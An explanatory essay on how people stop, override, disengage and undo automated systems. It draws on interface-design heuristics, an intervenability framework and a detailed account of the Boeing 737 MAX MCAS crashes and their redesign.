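# Escape controls in automated systems: how people stop, override, switch off and undo automatic behaviour

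## What an escape control is

An escape control is anything that lets a person stop, override, switch off or undo the behaviour of an automated system. An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a task without someone directing each step. Examples of escape controls include the brake pedal that cancels a car's cruise control, the red stop button on a factory press, the setting that turns off a recommendation feed and the command that restores a deleted file. These controls differ in what they do to the system and in how long their effect lasts.

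Fabien Girardin raised the question in general terms in *When Automation Bites Back*, a January 2019 essay for the design studio Near Future Laboratory. He began with Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018 while its pilots struggled against an automatic anti-stall system. He then described everyday struggles with YouTube's automatic choice of the next video and with navigation software that misleads a driver. The studio had been observing how people live with everyday technology, and Girardin reported that some digital products left them feeling "locked in" with no "escape" key. He did not equate the consequences, and described most of the everyday cases as harmless frustrations.

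Girardin sorted these cases into two groups, clumsy and dishonest automation. Clumsy automation is poorly calibrated, or its designers disregarded unusual situations, as when a voice assistant cannot understand a certain accent or a navigation system uses obsolete road data. Designers can reduce such failures, but in his view they cannot plan for every one. Dishonest automation is designed to resist its user's demands and is hard to disengage, because somebody earns money when the user stays. His examples were cloud backup services that push customers to store ever more, app updates that need ever more processing power, and YouTube's recommendations, which he said promote engagement and tend to guide people against their interest.

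The line between the two groups depends on the designer's intention, which a user cannot see. Girardin offered no internal documents or measurements to show that the makers of backup services meant to trap anyone, and he hedged about updates, writing that they work "almost in a deliberate attempt" to make hardware obsolete. His definition of dishonest automation also combines two properties that don't always occur together, since a system may resist every command and still have an obvious off switch. The anti-stall system had a clumsy origin, an incorrect sensor reading, yet it both resisted the pilots and was hard for them to disengage. Motive affects remedies, because a company that profits from a missing exit has little reason to add one. But even without knowing what anybody intended, an outsider can check whether a person can get out.

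### Four kinds of escape

A car that parks itself is a useful example for distinguishing the kinds of escape. The driver picks a space and starts the manoeuvre, and the car then steers and moves back and forth, sometimes with nobody inside. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) discusses this example at length and is the source of the children and the tree mentioned below.

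To *stop* a system is to halt a running process, without determining what happens to its effects. For example, a driver sees a group of small children approaching and halts the car until they have passed. The car stays where it was, perhaps slantwise across the lane.

To *override* it is to make one's own command prevail over the system's while the system stays on. The driver notices that the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree and makes it change direction sooner, and the system then finishes parking. An override depends on authority, meaning how much the person and the system can each do to the car and whose command prevails when they conflict. Rule-makers sometimes have to specify this. In September 2025, CLEPA and OICA, the industry bodies for car-parts suppliers and vehicle manufacturers, proposed an amendment to the United Nations regulation on steering equipment.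 Their proposal, *UN R79* (2025), would let a driver slow a remote parking manoeuvre, even to a standstill, earlier than the system intends.

*Disengagement* means switching a system or feature off. For example, a driver turns off the parking assistant and parks by hand, and the assistant does nothing until somebody turns it on again.

To *undo* is to reverse an effect that the system has already had. If the car has parked too close to a wall for the passenger door to open, driving it back to where it started undoes the parking. But if the car scraped the wall on the way in, moving it won't restore the paint. The driver then needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an effect nobody can reverse, such as paying for the repair.

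An approval prompt differs from an escape control because it asks for permission before an action. If a dashboard message asks whether to park in a space and the driver taps "yes", the prompt cannot help when a child appears three seconds later. People who see prompts repeatedly also get used to them and agree without reading. List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* argues that louder and larger warnings in software do not seem to cure this habit, so designers should replace them with undo. InformIT's *Bad UI of the Week* applies the same reasoning to browser windows, which should close without asking and come back on request, but concedes that a mail program cannot take back a message that has already left the machine. When an action cannot be undone, asking first may be the best protection available.

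### From the Escape key to design guidelines

The word "escape" first had a different meaning in computing. In *That Powerful ESCAPE Character*, Bemer recalls proposing the character around 1960, when he was a programmer at IBM and computer makers used incompatible codes for letters and symbols. It signalled to the receiving machine that what followed belonged to another character set, so "escape" meant leaving one code for another. The key became a general way to interrupt only later, on personal computers. In *Who Made That Escape Key?* (Kennedy, 2012), Jack Dennerlein, a specialist in how people interact with computers, explains what a person means by pressing it: "Stop what you're doing. I need to take control."

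Bemer's own account gives a reason to doubt that an Escape key would have stopped HAL. On the IBM PC and its successors, pressing the key only sends a numerical code, and the effect depends on the program that receives it. The key would have stopped HAL only if HAL's software had acted on that code. A control that reaches the machine only through the program causing the trouble works only while that program responds to it.

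Usability researchers treat a way out as a general principle of interface design. In 1990, Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich drew up a list of heuristics, or rules of thumb for judging an interface. Nielsen revised the list in 1994, and according to Nielsen (2023), in *The 10 Usability Heuristics Reimagined*, it has not changed since. The third heuristic, "user control and freedom", is that people often act by mistake and so need a clearly marked "emergency exit", in the wording of Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics*. A fuller version, which Müller-Birn (2023) reproduces for students in *Heuristic Evaluation*, adds that users should be able to leave without going through an extended dialogue, and that the design should support undo and redo. According to GroupLab's *Clearly Marked Exits*, visibility matters because people should not have to search for the exit when they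 are in unfamiliar territory and afraid of losing data.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman included "Permit easy reversal of actions" as the sixth of his *Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, which date from 1985. Part of the reasoning is psychological, since people who know they can reverse a mistake are less anxious and more willing to try unfamiliar options. Shneiderman also noted that undo may reverse a single action, one data-entry task or a whole group of actions. The designer of a self-parking car would have to choose between undoing the last turn of the wheel and undoing the entire manoeuvre.

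Nielsen's rule deals with a person's own slips, such as choosing the wrong menu item, but an automated system also does things that the person never chose. Partly for this reason, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, find the traditional heuristics too narrow and propose fourteen more. One of them, "Defer to People", requires that users be able to take full control of an automated system because they are responsible for what it does. Eight practitioners commented on the list in a first round and thirteen in a second, but Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to test whether it leads to better designs.

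More evidence supports the 18 guidelines for products with AI features in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), which distilled them from 168 earlier recommendations. Three of the 18 concern escape. "Support efficient dismissal" means making it easy to dismiss or ignore a service the user does not want. "Support efficient correction" means making it easy to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong. "Provide global controls" means letting the user set in general what the system monitors and how it behaves. If a voice assistant mishears a reminder, a user might dismiss the suggested reminder, correct its time, or change the assistant's settings for good.

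When eleven members of the research team tried out an early draft, several counted changing a setting as a correction, so the team added the word "global" to distinguish the two. The difference matters in practice because correcting one reminder doesn't prevent the assistant from mishearing the next, and changing a setting affects later behaviour but may leave today's wrong reminder in place.

Amershi and colleagues then asked 49 practitioners of interface design to look for examples of each guideline in 20 popular products. The participants found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it violated one. The guideline on global controls was among those that were relevant to many products and often violated. One participant reported that even the settings page offered no way to customise an autocomplete function. The products date from 2019 or earlier. The participants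 were professionals recruited through mailing lists at a large software company, and they had up to a week for the task. If they could not find a control, an ordinary user in a hurry probably could not either, but their finding one is weaker evidence that such a user would.

### Interrupting a system without shutting it down

Most of these guidelines assume that someone is using the software at the time. Herrmann considers automation that runs largely unattended, where nobody has time to supervise every step, and asks how people should occasionally intervene. He wants such automation to have a property he calls intervenability. An intervention is an unplanned human action that changes the behaviour of an automated process for a limited time or a single case, after which the automation takes over again.

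Herrmann uses the brake assistant in lorries to show how an intervention button differs from an emergency stop. When a car joins the motorway close in front of a lorry, the assistant may brake even if the driver does not want it to. Some drivers switch it off in such places and occasionally forget to switch it on again, which brings back the risk of the rear-end collisions it is meant to prevent. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time, then reactivate it and signal that it was active again. An emergency stop can also cause a costly interruption and a slow restart, so people avoid pressing it and let a faulty process run or improvise a workaround.

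Intervention also differs from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. Herrmann's example of an intervention is turning a knob on an office coffee machine to add water to one cup, which leaves the next person's coffee unchanged. If nearly everyone turns the knob, somebody should reconfigure the machine by changing the preset amount of water.

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels of mental effort, measured by how much planning they involve. Each level has one form for continuous control, as in a car or a smart home, and another for decisions about separate cases, as in a warehouse that orders its own stock.

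| Level | What the person does | Continuous control | Decisions on cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts for a set time or until the situation changes | Parking waits until children have passed | An order waits until a storm is over |
| 2 | Takes over in detail, or alters one decision | The driver steers past a construction site | The user enters the special needs of an emergency |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the moment | The car slows down through scenic country | Certain goods lose their priority |
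| 4 | Changes a setting to see what happens | A higher threshold tests whether an alarm was needed | The route planner avoids a road to test whether deliveries get faster |
| 5 | Changes settings for a future period | Garden watering drops for some days | Some orders wait for a supplier's new warranties |
| 6 | Influences several linked processes and watches for side effects | Several appliances wait for sunshine | An order waits for a court ruling although other deliveries depend on it |

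Level 1 is a stop with a built-in resumption, and level 2 is close to an override. The higher levels are ways of steering the automation, and they suit a plant manager who has an afternoon to act better than a driver who has two seconds. Disengagement is outside the scale because Herrmann wants the system to remain active in the background. He includes undo separately in his requirements for the interface, where a user should be able to cancel an alarm, for instance, or reverse the intervention itself.

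The evidence for the scheme is thin. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, without testing them on users. He knows of single features, such as the party mode on a heating system, but of no complete intervention interface to study. The scheme's automatic resumption is also risky. It protects a driver who forgets to turn the automation back on, but if the automation is faulty, it brings the fault back. Herrmann also allows for a system that ends an intervention by itself if the intervention might lead to danger. This is sensible if the system judges the danger correctly, but if it is wrong, it takes away the person's authority.

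### Four questions to ask of any escape control

These ideas leave four questions to put to a particular control, whatever the machine.

A person has to be able to find and reach an escape control in time to use it. Tesla's "Actually Smart Summon" feature lets an owner move a car over short distances by phone, and releasing the button in the app stops the car. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in January 2025. It knew of several alleged crashes, with this feature and its predecessor, in which users had too little time to react, even though they only had to release the button. The regulator closed the case in April 2026. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) covers an estimated 2,585,000 cars and attributes minor property damage to the system's limited view of its surroundings and its response to blocked cameras or parking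 gates. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) cites reports of about 100 crashes and none of injuries or deaths. Low speed probably limited the harm in those crashes more than the button did, but a count of crashes doesn't show how many others the button prevented.

An escape control can be as hard to find as it is to reach. UNECE's *UN R79* (2021) records negotiations in which carmakers proposed that a driver parking a car remotely could make a continuous movement instead of keeping a remote control pressed. The British expert asked how the driver would know how to stop the car.

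An escape control can work without fixing the cause of the trouble. Herrmann separates what a system senses from what it decides and what it does. An automated car may head for a tree because its camera is dirty, or because nothing in its rules protects the soil around trees. Grabbing the wheel saves the tree in either case, while cleaning the camera helps only if the dirt is the cause.

Persistence is how long a stop, override or disengagement lasts before the system acts again. It is too long if a lorry driver switches off an assistant for a slip road and the assistant stays off afterwards. It is too short if a parking car resumes after thirty seconds while a child is still behind it. An escape should last until the reason for it has gone, which a timer cannot detect.

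Escape controls differ in the state they leave a system in. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a halted system does no further harm. A system without power is not always in a safe state. A car that stops halfway into a space on a slope needs its brakes to hold, and someone must still be able to move it if it is blocking an ambulance's exit.

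## Override: the anti-stall system of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea soon after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. On each, a single faulty sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

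Pilots could override MCAS and also switch it off, although people often say they had no way to switch it off. On the evening before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew flying the same aircraft with the same fault used the switches and landed safely. It is harder to explain why controls that worked as designed did not save two of the three crews who needed them.

### What MCAS did and why Boeing added it

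The elevators, hinged panels at the tail of a 737, raise and lower its nose when the pilot moves the control column. The horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, does the same by tilting as a whole. Pilots tilt it, which they call "trimming", so that the aircraft holds its attitude without anyone pushing or pulling on the column. A scale in the cockpit shows the stabiliser's position from 0 units, fully nose-down, to about 17, fully nose-up, and each unit is one degree of movement. If the stabiliser is much too far nose-down, the pilot has to pull hard on the column to keep the nose up.

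The MAX had larger engines than the model before it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found during early design that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. Boeing changed the aircraft's shape in places and added MCAS, which trimmed the nose down at high angles so that the pilot had to pull harder to raise it further. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle predictably as it neared a stall, not to take over and recover from one, so "anti-stall system" is a loose name.

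MCAS acted only if the pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. The aircraft had a vane on each side of the fuselage to measure that angle, and two flight control computers. Each computer used only the vane on its own side, and only one computer at a time could command the trim, so a false reading from a single vane could activate MCAS.

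The aircraft checked the vanes for electrical faults and for angles beyond their mechanical range, but it did not reject a false angle within that range. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigators, records one such false angle. Shortly after lift-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right vane's never went above 15.3, and the computers kept using the left reading.

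Boeing increased MCAS's authority during development. The system was originally intended for medium speeds, measured as a fraction of the speed of sound. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend it to low speeds, where air exerts less force on the stabiliser and a larger movement is needed for the same effect. The Indonesian investigators put the increased limit at 2.5 degrees, according to findings reproduced on the blog roy737. In the Ethiopian flight data, the first activation lasted nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1, which matches this figure. The limit applied to each activation separately, and there was no limit on the total movement from several activations.

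### What each control could do

When an aircraft dives, the pilot pulls the control column back. On all 737s this raises the elevators, and it normally also interrupts any trim command in the opposite direction. This second effect is a good override because the pilot can stop the trim without knowing which system is causing it. But MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing modified the switches connected to the first officer's column so that pulling no longer interrupted the trim while MCAS was active. The pilots could still raise the elevators, but they had to pull harder as the stabiliser moved further nose-down.

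The electric trim switches, on the outer side of each control wheel, had more authority. Pressing them overrode MCAS at once and moved the stabiliser in the direction the pilot wanted. But MCAS reset when the pilot released the switches, and if the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds later, it trimmed nose-down again. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, traces this behaviour to an assumption that pilots would always trim the aircraft completely back to neutral. The designers expected the angle of attack to be truly high, and only temporarily. A vane stuck on a false reading kept the measured angle too high for the whole flight, so each override reset MCAS and allowed it to activate again.

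Pilots could disengage MCAS with either of two cutout switches on the console between their seats. Moving a switch to CUTOUT removed power from the trim motor, so MCAS's commands had no effect until somebody moved the switch back.

The cutout switches were a poor way to turn off MCAS. They were part of the procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", a general fault in which the trim moves without a command, and Boeing had not described MCAS in its pilot manuals before the first crash. Crews had to recognise the fault from its effects. Boeing expected them to identify continuous nose-down trim as a runaway, but MCAS trimmed in bursts and stopped whenever the pilot pressed the trim switches. The cutout also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, which was the easiest way to correct what MCAS had already done.

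After a cutout, the pilots had to trim by hand, using wheels beside the console that are connected to the stabiliser by cables. Gripping a wheel stops the trim even while the motor is running. Turning it moves the stabiliser, but one unit of trim takes about 15 turns, so reversing a full activation of 2.5 units would take nearly 40.

The effort needed for each turn of the wheel rises with airspeed and with the distance from correct trim. A post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, quotes investigators' tests on a ground rig. At 340 knots (630 km/h), the aircraft's maximum operating speed, and with the stabiliser correctly set, turning the wheel took a force of 21 pounds (10 kg). The wheel moved in jerks, and the participants judged that 15 turns would be tiring. With the stabiliser 1.5 units out of position, the expected force was 35 pounds (16 kg), and the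 participants needed both hands to turn the wheel. The post is a second-hand source, but other tests gave similar results. FlightGlobal's *Simulator tests demonstrate 737 Max manual trim difficulties* describes outcomes ranging from pilots struggling with the wheel to being unable to trim at all. AVweb's *Rollercoaster Technique Could Have Helped 737 MAX Crews* draws on simulator runs by a US crew and says the Ethiopian aircraft may have been too fast and too far out of trim to recover with the wheel alone.

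MCAS operated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, so extending the flaps or engaging the autopilot would also have stopped it, although neither control was there for that purpose. However, the autopilot would not engage if a pilot was applying more than 5 pounds of force to the column, and a pilot pulling against MCAS was usually applying many times that.

### Three flights with the same fault

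| | Lion Air, previous evening | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two vanes | About 20° | About 21° | 59°, later 49° |
| MCAS activations | Several | 27 | 4, one of them without effect |
| Electric trim | Countered each activation at first | Countered the first 22, then fell behind | Only partly restored the trim |
| Cutout switches | Off, on, then off until landing | Not used | Off for about two and a half minutes, then on |
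| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | Crashed after about 11 minutes | Crashed after about 6 minutes |

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left vane of a Lion Air 737 MAX to fix faulty speed and altitude displays. The replacement read about 20 degrees too high. The engineer had not recorded the values from the installation test, and KNKT found that photographs offered as evidence of the test showed a different aircraft.

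On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and kept going throughout. After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds, and the pilots trimmed back. This happened several more times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming by itself. The captain then moved the cutout switches to CUTOUT, which cut power to the trim motor. When he moved them back to normal, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again and left it off. This test gave the crew good evidence of which system was at fault, and they did not need to know about MCAS to run it. They had been countering each activation with electric trim, so the aircraft was probably close to correct trim when the captain cut the power. They trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

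FlightGlobal's *Ill-fated 737 Max crew left unaware of prior flight* quotes KNKT as saying that knowing about the new vane may have helped the accident crew. The investigators also called the previous flight's captain's decision to continue to Jakarta, with a stall warning active throughout, "highly unusual".

The next crew did not benefit from what he had discovered. The captain's entries in the aircraft's log described disagreeing speed and altitude displays and a warning light about the column's artificial feel, but did not mention the cutout switches. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests that the aircraft passed, and released it at 2:30 a.m.

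#### Lion Air 610

Less than four hours later the aircraft took off as Flight 610. The stick shaker started again, the captain's and first officer's instruments disagreed, and the pilots tried to work out which readings to trust. Just under two minutes after take-off the flaps were fully up and the trim ran nose-down for ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps to go out again and trimmed the nose up. MCAS could not act with the flaps out, so the crew had stopped it, apparently without knowing. They later retracted the flaps, and the cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of the decision. MCAS activated the same second the flaps reached their final position.

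KNKT's second-by-second record shows 21 MCAS activations between the final retraction of the flaps and the captain's handover to the first officer, and the crew countered each one with nose-up trim. An earlier activation, before the crew extended the flaps again, brings the total to 22. The NTSB, relying on the preliminary reports, wrote of more than 20 activations in about six minutes, as did newspapers.

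During this exchange the captain kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet, and the stabiliser mostly stayed between about 4.5 and 6.3 units. The captain had asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which was a reasonable choice given the displays but the wrong one. The first officer took more than a minute to find it, then read it aloud while air traffic control sent a series of new headings. Nothing in the record shows either pilot identifying the trim as the main problem.

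After more than five minutes of this, the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's chronology records no explanation from the captain about the trim. MCAS activated five more times in 54 seconds. The first officer pressed the trim switches after four of these activations, but only for one to four seconds at a time, whereas the captain had often held them for five to seven. The stabiliser moved from 5.4 units to 0.3, almost to the end of its range. The first officer was pulling on the control column with a force of 93 pounds (42 kg) when the aircraft was already falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute. MCAS was active when the recording stopped.

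The captain's override had worked only because he kept repeating it. It made no lasting change to the aircraft, so when he handed over the controls, the first officer faced the same fault without the captain's habit of countering it.

#### Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian crew came closer to following the official procedure. By March 2019 the US regulator had issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a wrong angle-of-attack reading. The regulator told pilots to set the cutout switches to "cutout" and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

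The left vane failed just after lift-off and the captain's stick shaker started. He tried three times to engage the autopilot. It engaged on the third attempt and disconnected after 32 seconds. With the autopilot off and the flaps up, MCAS acted for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain pulled back on the column with about 90 pounds (41 kg) of force, then trimmed nose-up for only two seconds, which raised the stabiliser to 2.3. MCAS activated again. This time he held the trim switches for nine seconds, which stopped the activation early and returned the stabiliser to 2.3 units. Most of the nose-down trim from the first activation remained.

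The first officer suggested the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. They moved the switches about 38 seconds after the first MCAS activation began. This worked, and the stabiliser did not move when MCAS gave a third nose-down command five seconds later. But the pilots now had to hold up the nose of an aircraft that was far out of trim, flying at 332 knots (615 km/h) and accelerating.

More than a minute passed before the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it wasn't and offered to try by hand. The voice recorder picked up a click like the handle of the trim wheel folding out, and five seconds later the first officer reported that trimming by hand wasn't working either. By then the aircraft had passed its maximum operating speed, and it later settled between 360 and 375 knots, so conditions were at least as hard as in the fastest rig tests. For the rest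 of this phase the crew pulled with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg). The nose tended to rise when both men pulled and to sink when only one did.

After two and a half minutes the captain said "Put them up", and the recorder picked up a sound like the cutout switches returning to normal. He then ordered the autopilot on. KNKT's description of the 737 MAX lists normal cutout switches among the conditions for engaging the autopilot, so he may have restored the power for this reason, and he may also have wanted electric trim. The autopilot did not engage. The crew made two brief nose-up inputs with the electric switches, which show that the motor was working again. MCAS was working again too, and five seconds after the second input it activated for the fourth time, moving the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. The aircraft pitched into a dive, and the recording ended 23 seconds after MCAS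 activated.

The crew might have saved the aircraft with a long press of the electric trim switches before using the cutout, or in the few seconds after they restored the power. Neither control was enough alone. The crew had to undo the anti-stall system's movement with the switches, then prevent another with the cutout, before the aircraft's speed made the hand wheel useless.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

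Boeing's safety assessment depended on how pilots would respond in the first moments after MCAS activated by mistake. The NTSB's review lists four assumptions that Boeing took from the regulator's guidance. The first was that a crew would readily recognise an unwanted input and counteract it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a special procedure. The second was that this would not take exceptional skill or strength. The third was that the pilot would act immediately to remove any heavy control force, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's speed or configuration. The fourth was that trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised.

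On this basis Boeing classified a mistaken activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure may increase the pilots' workload or reduce their control of the aircraft, and the safeguards against it can be weaker than those against a hazardous or catastrophic one. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016, pilots evaluated the change in a simulator and the classification stayed the same.

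The pilots' first responses were slower than the immediate action that had been assumed. Flight records from Lion Air 610 put the first nose-up trim 11 seconds after the first activation began. On the Ethiopian flight it took 14 seconds, and by then MCAS had completed its full movement. In the later exchange on Lion Air 610, the captain or first officer interrupted every activation within about seven seconds, but the captain did not go from countering the trim to disengaging it. A reaction-time requirement would not have covered this, because he reacted quickly with a control whose effect lasted five seconds.

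The Ethiopian pilots pulled on the control column with an average force of more than 90 pounds for two and a half minutes, because the normal means of trimming that force away had no power. Official guidance assumed that such heavy forces would not exist "for any significant duration", because the pilot would trim them away.

The NTSB mainly criticised how Boeing had tested its assumptions. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the broken vane that would cause the activation, so the pilots did not experience its other effects: a shaking column, a stall warning and messages that the speeds and altitudes disagreed. On all three real flights, these effects began before MCAS activated or at the same time. The Ethiopian captain's display marked his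 whole speed range as dangerous, while the first officer's correctly showed that the aircraft was too fast.

An alert that the two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed might have helped a crew find the cause. Boeing had intended the alert to work on every MAX, but a software mistake limited it to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20 per cent of airlines had bought. Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines had not bought the display. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 and judged that it did not affect safety. The alert's value is uncertain, since its procedure did not ask the crew to do anything and would not have directed them to the cutout switches.

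The NTSB recommended that the regulator make Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts a failure can produce, and that it require the same of other manufacturers. It also called for tested methods of predicting how pilots respond. A joint study by the regulator and the industry had already found in 2002 that the existing ways of assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

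#### How much was pilot error?

The pilots also made mistakes. Indonesian investigators faulted the Lion Air first officer for not following a checklist that could have stopped MCAS, and both pilots for poor coordination, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019). In the first officer's training records, examiners had for years noted difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand, weak awareness of the situation and trouble managing stress.

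The Ethiopian case is more contentious. The engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight, partly because false data from the same broken vane left the automatic throttle without valid commands, and the pilots received no explicit alert about this. The rising speed made the trim wheel harder to turn. Both pilots had remarked on the speed, and they could still have pulled the throttle levers back by hand. The captain's first trim input was also too short, and the crew restored power to the trim motor, contrary to the directive.

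EAIB's final report concentrated on Boeing's design. NTSB, which had taken part in the investigation, objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance. EAIB published the report without these comments, so NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of releasing them itself. A month later, NTSB (2023) added objections to several findings. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked as a safety executive at Airbus, complained in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that the investigators should have explored why the crew "failed to take meaningful action". His complaint is fair, because a design team needs to know why people did not use a control within reach.

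Better pilots would not necessarily have been enough. In 2019 the NTSB argued that designers should limit the consequences of human error, and it found that none of the three crews, including the one that survived, had responded as Boeing assumed. Three crews are too few to estimate a success rate, but they were licensed airline crews on scheduled flights, the people for whom Boeing had designed the controls. If their safety depended on diagnosing an unfamiliar fault amid false warnings and then using two controls in the right order, the design was too demanding.

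### How the redesign changed the pilots' authority

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash. Boeing described three changes to MCAS in a 2019 statement on the Lion Air report. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the redesigned system in November 2020.

MCAS now compares the readings from the two vanes and acts only if they agree. On all three flights the readings differed by about 20 degrees or more, so the new version would not have activated. When the readings disagree, the pilot flies without MCAS and loses the handling improvement it was meant to provide. Boeing accepted this loss to protect against a single false reading.

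The second change is that MCAS activates only once in response to a false high angle reading, so a pilot who trims against it no longer has to do so again five seconds later. This would have made a great difference to the Lion Air captain, who successfully overrode MCAS 22 times but could not stop it from activating again.

Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that a pilot can always overcome it with the column. The original design had removed the column's ability to interrupt the trim. MCAS may still trim against a pilot who is pulling back. However, a pilot who pulls back instinctively, without knowing about MCAS, should now keep control.

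The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) is by specialists who had no routine part in certifying the aircraft. They reviewed the software, tested failures in Boeing's engineering simulator and concluded that the redesign was safe for a return to service. They also checked new monitors that detect faults in the flight control computers, a danger found during the simulator tests. Pilots had to complete a session in a full flight simulator, and Boeing revised several emergency procedures.

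The board accepted a Boeing study's finding that turning the hand wheel does not take exceptional strength anywhere within the aircraft's certified limits. That finding is hard to apply to the Ethiopian flight, because the aircraft was above its maximum operating speed when the first officer gave up on the wheel. The redesign makes crews much less likely to need the wheel after an MCAS failure, but they could still need it after a different trim fault. The board recommended special training on the trim system for pilots of every 737 series, including the older ones.

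Another of the NTSB's requests was still open when the MAX returned to service. The board wanted Boeing to give the message about disagreeing airspeeds a suitable priority, so that pilots facing several alerts at once would know what to do first. This problem had been a major part of the board's criticism a year earlier.

### Should either side always win?

All of these changes give the pilot more authority. That is a sensible response to two accidents in which the system acted wrongly, but MCAS exists because pilots can make mistakes too. Curran, Kennings and Shin simulated both kinds of error in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (2024). In the original design a fixed rule favoured the system, so a false sensor reading could put the aircraft into a dive from which the pilot could not recover. The redesign favours the pilot, and it failed in the simulation when MCAS should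 have corrected a dangerous input from the pilot.

The proposed alternative, SA-MCAS (semi-autonomous MCAS), gives neither the pilot nor the automatic system permanent priority. When their commands conflict, it decides which to follow in the circumstances. In the simulations it avoided the failures of both fixed rules. The task would be harder in a real cockpit, because SA-MCAS also needs reliable data about the aircraft, and on both MAX flights the data had failed. It would also bring back a problem from the original MCAS in a new form, because a pilot in an emergency could not be certain beforehand that pulling on the column would override the automatic command.

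## Limits that a pilot cannot override

Boeing responded to the 737 MAX crashes by giving pilots more authority over one automatic system. Airbus takes a different approach. On its new models since the A320, which entered service in 1988, computers enforce limits that the pilot cannot exceed by moving the stick in normal operation. The two largest makers of airliners have therefore disagreed for decades about whether pilots should always be able to override the computers.

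### Hard and soft limits

An aircraft flies safely only within a certain range of speeds, angles and loads, called its flight envelope. On a modern Airbus, computers turn the pilot's sidestick movements into commands to the control surfaces, so they can also keep the aircraft inside the envelope. If the pilot holds the stick fully to one side, the aircraft banks to 67 degrees and no further. Pulling the stick fully back raises the angle of attack only to a maximum set below the stall. These are hard limits, which a person cannot exceed however forcefully they act.

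Boeing's 777, which entered service in 1995, has soft limits, which resist or warn the pilot but give way to deliberate action. If the aircraft banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards a shallower angle, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force. MCAS, on the 737 MAX, departed from this practice because pulling the column back no longer interrupted the trim.

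Each approach has an advantage in an emergency. An Airbus pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and climb as steeply as the computers allow, without judging how close the wing is to stalling. A Boeing pilot has to make that judgement, but can overload the airframe if that is the only way to avoid hitting the mountain.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes protections of this kind mathematically, as a filter between whoever is flying and the controls. The filter takes in the state of the aircraft, *x*, and the desired command, *u*<sub>des</sub>, and puts out the actual command, *u*<sub>act</sub>. If the desired command is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest safe command. The pilot cannot prevent this substitution if the limit is hard, but can use enough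 force to override a soft limit and make *u*<sub>act</sub> equal *u*<sub>des</sub> again.

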